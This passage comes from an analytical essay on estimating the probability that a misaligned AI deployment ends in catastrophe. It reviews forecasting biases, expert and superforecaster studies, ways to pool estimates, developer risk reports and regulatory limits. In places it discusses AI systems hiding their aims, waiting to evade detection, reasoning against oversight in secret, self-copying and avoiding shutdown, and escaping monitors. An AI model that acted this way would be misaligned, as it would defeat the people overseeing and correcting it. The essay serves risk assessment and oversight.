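Some of the gap might come from the method. Soares argues that breaking an event into steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to give answers that are too low, because people choose middling probabilities for each step to seem reasonably uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. If every step gets 50%, the result is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, whatever the event. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures.

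A second cause of the fallacy is that people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. One of Soares's examples is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump. Carlsmith explains that if Trump was simply a very effective campaigner, this would help him at every stage of winning the nomination. Each stage he survived should have raised the forecast for the next. The shared causes described earlier should raise the later probabilities in an estimate of r in the same way.

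A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that anyone can lower an estimate by adding steps. If an estimator adds ten conditions that are certain to hold but cautiously gives each one 99%, the final estimate falls by about a tenth.

One way to test for the fallacy is to compare the product of each person's answers with their direct estimate of the total risk by 2070. The table lists forecasters whose two figures differ.

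| Forecaster | Six steps multiplied | Overall risk as stated | Stated ÷ multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster AI Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| Superforecaster AI Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | "a couple percent" | about 5 |
| Superforecaster Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Soares | 69% | over 77% | over 1.1 |
| Superforecaster Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

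Six of the seven stated a higher risk than their steps imply, as Soares would predict. Garfinkel says his second figure is what he would have guessed at the time, and he was surprised that the product was so small. He thinks the number of steps may have biased his answer downwards, even if the argument does have that many.

For 13 of the 21 superforecasters, the stated total matches the product of their answers apart from rounding. They probably multiplied their own answers and wrote down the result, so the match can't show whether those answers were too low.

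The two largest mismatches have a partial explanation other than the fallacy. Expert 4 gave the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe only 6%, and Expert 9 gave it only 10%. If both had disempowerment in mind when they stated their totals, that premise should be left out of the multiplication. The mismatch then shrinks from a factor of 700 to about 42 for Expert 4, and from 37 to under 4 for Expert 9. They may also have been thinking of catastrophes that could happen without all of Carlsmith's premises being true.

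The habit of giving middling answers can't account for the lowest values of r. Answering 50% at each of three steps would give 12.5%, but the superforecasters' pooled r is 0.5%. Their 5% for disempowerment is too low to be a middling answer. Failing to imagine the earlier steps could still explain that 5%. A forecaster who gives it may be picturing today's institutions facing their first AI disaster, when the question is about institutions that have already failed to prevent a very large one.

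Answering directly can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Carlsmith's example is the claim that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. These events are separate requirements, and anyone who judged the story as a whole, without multiplying their probabilities, would greatly overestimate its likelihood. Somebody who gives a direct figure for AI catastrophe may likewise have one vivid story in mind and not notice how many things it requires. Carlsmith thinks the argument has at least three separate parts: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is hard, and that people fail to cope. Reasonable people can doubt each for different reasons.

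He thinks the skill lies in choosing steps that match the argument's real structure. If one factor, such as how fast AI improves, affects several steps, an estimator should make it a separate step and give the later probabilities for each case. The two-worlds calculation in the section on shared causes does this.

### Asking what success requires

Soares argues that shortening the list of steps does not fix the bias, because the estimator has still chosen a framing in which catastrophe requires every step to go wrong and survival requires only one to go right. With six steps, giving each about a 50% chance of going wrong makes survival look 98% likely.

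One could just as easily list the conditions for survival. In Soares's example, people need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

Lifland reached a similar view by thinking about board games, where good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. He thinks Carlsmith's questions lead people to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity, when they should also ask how people could reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Reaching that state is harder than preventing disaster from one system, because a single careless developer is enough to prevent it. This may justify probabilities of catastrophe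 so high that they feel overconfident.

Carlsmith answered that asking about a good future would be too broad, since it would include misuse of AI and other dangers outside his subject. He accepted that a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system is necessary. But he doubted Soares's list, because some people would survive without having all three items. For example, researchers who were not especially competent might still solve an easy version of the problem.

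An estimator can use both approaches and compare the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steps to catastrophe after a misaligned deployment have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, which gives an r of 10%. Suppose the same person thinks lasting success requires people to remove the system completely (80%), prevent other developers from repeating the mistake (70%), and keep doing so for twenty years (80%), which gives a 45% chance of success. The two estimates leave 45% of cases unaccounted for. Some will be lucky escapes, in which people survive without meeting every requirement for success, and others will be catastrophes that the listed steps miss. The estimator's r could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 55%, depending on how they divide these cases.

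### Why sceptics and worried experts stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its study, whose final estimates appeared earlier, to find out why sceptics and worried experts disagreed. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people in each group. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this work, and the worried experts spent a median of 31.

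The two groups barely converged. The worried group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. One reader noticed, though, that the sceptics' summary left out the point that opened the worried group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares and Lifland were making the same point.

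The researchers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Finding such abilities would worry the sceptics more, because they wanted demonstrations and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while not finding them would reassure the worried group. On average, one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The researchers note that this is partly unavoidable, since people who expected one answer to bring them together would already disagree less. Questions about the near-term economy and most AI capabilities were even weaker cruxes.

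The groups also worried about different things. The worried group found questions about alignment research most informative, while the sceptics found questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways most informative. Evidence that changed one group's estimate would often leave the other's unchanged.

The two groups nearly agreed when the question used a different outcome and deadline. The worried group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

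The researchers identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be hard for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond

The first affects both P(M) and r, the second mostly P(M), and the last two mostly r. The sceptics' late date also lowers any estimate of r that stops in 2100, because they thought much of the danger would come later.

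These beliefs rested on more general ones. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Debate about AI itself may not change which comparison each group chooses. Both groups also said they would find it highly informative to know whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests that social ties affect these estimates too.

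### Finding better questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find more informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters who had thought about AI risk. They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then gave a probability for each question and said how much either answer would change their view.

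The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate. A question about an event that would completely change the forecaster's mind still scores low if they are almost sure the event won't happen. Each score is a percentage of the maximum possible. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the researchers' questions were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

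The question of whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual scored highest, at 6.3%. The second highest, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away people's rights on a large scale by 2030, for example by stopping 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. The best question from the websites scored 0.3%. The top question is close to the question of whether downstream defences work, so its score suggests that even sceptical forecasters would revise their estimates if people handled a serious AI disaster badly.

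The study was small, and it relied on forecasts of low probabilities far in the future, which are hard to make. The experts were also all very worried and the superforecasters fairly sceptical, so we can't tell whether the two groups valued different questions because of their training or because of how worried they already were.

### How the forecasters have done since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes an earlier, larger project, a tournament held from June to October 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would reach a consensus if they argued in teams for prize money, but they didn't on most of the risks.

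The tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. A machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki says that superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts.

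This record is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' timing. In May 2023 they put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 12%. If AGI arrives sooner than they expected, misaligned systems will have longer to cause a catastrophe before 2070, and defenders will have had less time to prepare. Both would raise an r that counts only catastrophes before 2070. But their r was low because they expected people to contain the damage, and results on mathematics tests are little evidence of whether people would. No forecaster on either side has a track record of predicting that.

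Once the source of a disagreement is clear, each side still has to decide how much to change its estimate. One reader of the 2023 study thought that an argument that fails to persuade careful people with a good record is probably not strong enough to outweigh the general tendency of long, complicated predictions to be wrong. Carlsmith did not go that far, but he accepted that if higher figures from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view, then he, like anyone in his position, had to be at least a little less confident after seeing their lower ones. How much less depends on how surprised he was, and he had half expected them to be lower.

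## Reporting the number and setting limits with it

Other people can use an estimate of r only if they know what it refers to. For example, "r is 6%" could refer to one system or a whole industry, and to either extinction or disempowerment. The table lists what a usable report contains, filled in with the invented numbers from the event tree.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Misaligned deployment (M) | An APS system with aims that would lead it to seek power starts running with real influence, inside or outside the company that built it |
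| Catastrophe (C) | Permanent human disempowerment |
| Time window | Twenty years from a deployment in 2026 |
| Number of systems | One, together with its copies |
| Estimate and range | 6%; nine in ten combinations of the inputs give 0.3% to 25% |
| Dependence between steps | The inputs vary independently. If they were all low, all central or all high together, the average would be 21% |
| Missing routes | None included. A 2% chance of catastrophe without a bid for power would raise the estimate to 7% |
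| What would change it | Evidence that people stop such systems early four times in five would lower it to 2.5%. Three attempts instead of one would raise it to 17% |

Estimators most often neglect the dependence between steps. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models treat the steps as independent, rarely with any justification, although AI abilities tend to rise together. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling the dependence between each pair of steps would require many more guesses, so a simpler remedy is to give two figures, as the table does, one for independent inputs and one for inputs that move together.

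### Turning r into a limit on misaligned deployment

Suppose a government wants the total risk to stay below one in 10,000. The total is P(M) × r, so P(M) must be below 0.0001 divided by r. The last column of the next table shows how many independent deployments of similar systems, none of them misaligned, would demonstrate with 95% confidence that P(M) is below this limit. The number is roughly three divided by the limit.

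| Source of r | r | Largest acceptable P(M) | Clean deployments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.84 | 0.012% | 25,000 |
| Carlsmith | 0.25 | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| Superforecasters, pooled | 0.005 | 2% | 150 |
| Thorstad | 0.0015 | 7% | 45 |

Nobody will have 7,500 independent deployments of advanced systems to count, so if r is as high as Carlsmith thought, developers can't show from experience that they meet the limit. They would have to rely on argument and tests. Even a clean record would prove little about systems that can hide their aims.

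*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that a safety claim should have stronger evidence when failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. Aircraft designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie uses that number only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no comparable failure records or well-defined failure modes.

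Overestimating and underestimating the danger have different consequences. If the government accepts a 2% chance of misaligned deployment because it trusts the superforecasters, and Kokotajlo is right, the total risk is 1.7%, or 168 times the limit. If it allows only a 0.012% chance and the superforecasters are right, the total risk is about one in 1.7 million, but people lose the benefits of many systems that would have met the limit.

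A company considering a single release should instead use the chance of catastrophe that its own system would add if misaligned. That chance may be lower than r, as in the two-worlds example.

### Pooling several estimates

A government that can't choose between Kokotajlo, Carlsmith and Thorstad might average their values of 0.84, 0.25 and 0.0015. The arithmetic mean is 0.36, and the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is about 0.07. Using the arithmetic mean limits P(M) to about 0.03%, while using the geometric mean limits it to about 0.15%, which is five times as high.

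The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks the three estimates are equally likely to be correct. The chance of catastrophe is then (0.84 + 0.25 + 0.0015) / 3, or about 0.36. Kokotajlo's 0.84 contributes 77% of that total and Thorstad's 0.0015 about 0.1%. The high estimates largely determine expected loss because almost all of the probability of catastrophe comes from the cases where they are correct.

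The geometric mean is better for describing the middle of a group whose estimates differ by large factors. It could also be used in a decision if many people were estimating the same thing, made independent errors, and were each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because their errors would mostly cancel. These conditions don't hold for three people whose estimates differ by a factor of 560 because they disagree about how the world works. Suppose the middle estimate is 0.05 but the truth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.005. The chance of catastrophe is then about 0.25, five times the middle estimate.

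The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny values. If Thorstad's figure were ten times smaller, the geometric mean would fall by more than half, while the arithmetic mean would barely move. One superforecaster's answers gave an r of exactly zero, which would make the geometric mean of any group that included it zero.

A single high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean. If nine people estimate 0.001 and one estimates 0.95, the mean is about 0.10. The remedy is to give less weight to people whose reasons are poor, but a high estimate still matters unless its weight is very small. With 10% of the weight on Kokotajlo's estimate and 45% on each of the other two, the mean is still 0.20.

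Weather forecasters can choose weights by Bayesian model averaging, which Jackson and colleagues describe as counting each model in proportion to how well it has predicted past outcomes. Nobody has a record of predicting what follows a misaligned deployment, so any weights for r are a judgement. Jackson and colleagues add that models with very different totals may still agree on which safety measure helps most, and that this agreement may matter more than the totals.

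Estimators should pool people's total risks before pooling the parts. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer of Carlsmith's report both put the total at 2%, but split it very differently. Their figures were 0.024 and 0.36 for the first three premises, and up to 0.71 and 0.06 for r. Averaging each pair and multiplying the two averages gives over 7%, which neither of them believed. Dividing the average total by the average for the first three premises gives a pooled r of about 0.10, which is consistent with the 2% total.

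### What developers publish

No developer appears to have published a value of r. Anthropic comes closest, because its risk reports consider separately how likely misalignment is and whether people would catch it. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) examined possible pathways to catastrophe and described how much reassurance came from the model's abilities and aims, and from the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour. It found strong reassurance against harms that would need long, reliable work without detection, and less against harms from a single action.

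Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 gives its conclusion in words rather than as a number, calling the overall risk "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence about a system that would cause harm clumsily, but much weaker evidence about one that would wait for a better opportunity.

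In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the rating to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in hacking tests. That reason makes sense if the rating is meant to track expected harm, since a wider range of possible values can raise the average even when the central estimate stays the same.

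Anthropic's August report has a structure close to P(M) × r. For each kind of misalignment, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do and whether anyone would mitigate the harm. Anthropic regards the misalignment it has already observed as common but not very harmful. It thinks hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, but claims only that people would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm. So for the most worrying kind of system, Anthropic relies mainly on a low P(M).

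Converting those words into numbers shows how imprecise they are. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60% to 80%, so the harm goes unmitigated 20% to 40% of the time. To keep the total risk below one in 10,000, "very unlikely" would have to mean less than about one in 2,000 to one in 4,000. If it meant 1%, the risk would be 20 to 40 times the limit. These percentages are invented. The result is also not quite r, because the harm Anthropic has in mind includes actions that only raise the risk of a later disaster.

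Anthropic gives a four-step argument for why people would mitigate the more reversible harms from other kinds of misalignment. A misaligned model would probably try several times, many of the attempts would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. If each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 66% of the time.

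The August report also assumes that models probably can't reason or act against Anthropic's oversight in secret. This assumption supports the claim that severe misalignment is rare, since Anthropic would otherwise expect to have seen it, and the claim that staff would catch it. If the assumption is wrong, the estimates of P(M) and r are both too low. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about Claude Mythos Preview, examined abilities directly relevant to this assumption, including keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people can't read.

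OpenAI's documents contain less about r. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines cover only training, so they don't address what would happen after deployment.

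OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers deployment. It describes layers of protection, so that if one fails, others help prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff. It doesn't estimate how often the layers would fail together, which r depends on most. OpenAI has some relevant data, because it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems. The share of escapes that also evade the monitors would be a first measurement of how dependent containment and monitoring are on each other.

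A safety case does not have to contain a probability, but Jackson and colleagues regard the two as complementary. An estimate of r could be used as evidence in a safety case, which would then have to include reasons to believe the estimate.

### Limits that imply a value of r

Laws and company policies set limits on AI risk mostly in words or by capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a highly capable system to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. OpenAI has since said it is rewriting that framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

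California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues describe as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The damage figure is a thousandth of Carlsmith's $1 trillion, so even a numerical estimate under the law would provide little information about permanent disempowerment. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods but doesn't define those methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under both sets of rules, applies to internal systems only in some cases where the risk comes from getting around oversight. A report under it could therefore leave out some misaligned deployments inside the company.

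A regulator who sets one limit for misaligned deployment and another for catastrophe implicitly chooses a value of r, the probability of catastrophe given misaligned deployment. The nuclear guidelines for core damage and large early release imply an equivalent value of 0.1. If a government tolerated a 1% chance of misaligned deployment but wanted the risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000, it would be assuming an r of 0.01 or less. Among the named reviewers of Carlsmith's report whose answers give a value for r, only Thorstad's value is that low.

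Some researchers want thresholds to be probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a pause or an audit. The network includes the strength of the defences, so it contains something like r for hacking, but the standard version can't represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues also think setting a threshold may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates, whereas a lower bound may be enough for choosing between safety measures.

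*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the industry to limit how far AI can surpass people until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The proposal tries to keep r down by limiting the capability margin, which doesn't require anyone to agree on a number, but nobody could tell how much risk remained at the threshold.

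### Signs of a bad estimate

Outside checks on claims about AI safety are rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small and Navaie graded it alone. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations, but in a separate audit of eight papers, hardly any put a number on the remaining risk. Readers will therefore often have to check an estimate of r themselves, and any of these signs is a reason for distrust:

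- The estimator uses "loss of control" for both the starting event and the outcome.
- The estimate is a single precise figure, such as 6.3%, built from inputs that are guesses.
- The probability for each defence is its ordinary failure rate, although the other defences have already failed by that point.
- r is far below 1%, and the estimator has included nothing for routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed.
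- The evidence comes from weak systems, or only from cases that people caught.
- The same reason for hope lowers the estimate twice, for example when physical dependence reduces both the capability margin and a later step.
- The estimator cites the nuclear benchmark of 0.1 as if it were a measurement of AI defences.
- The estimate has no date, or the estimator hasn't revisited it since a much more capable system appeared.
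- The estimator can't name any observation that would raise or lower the figure.
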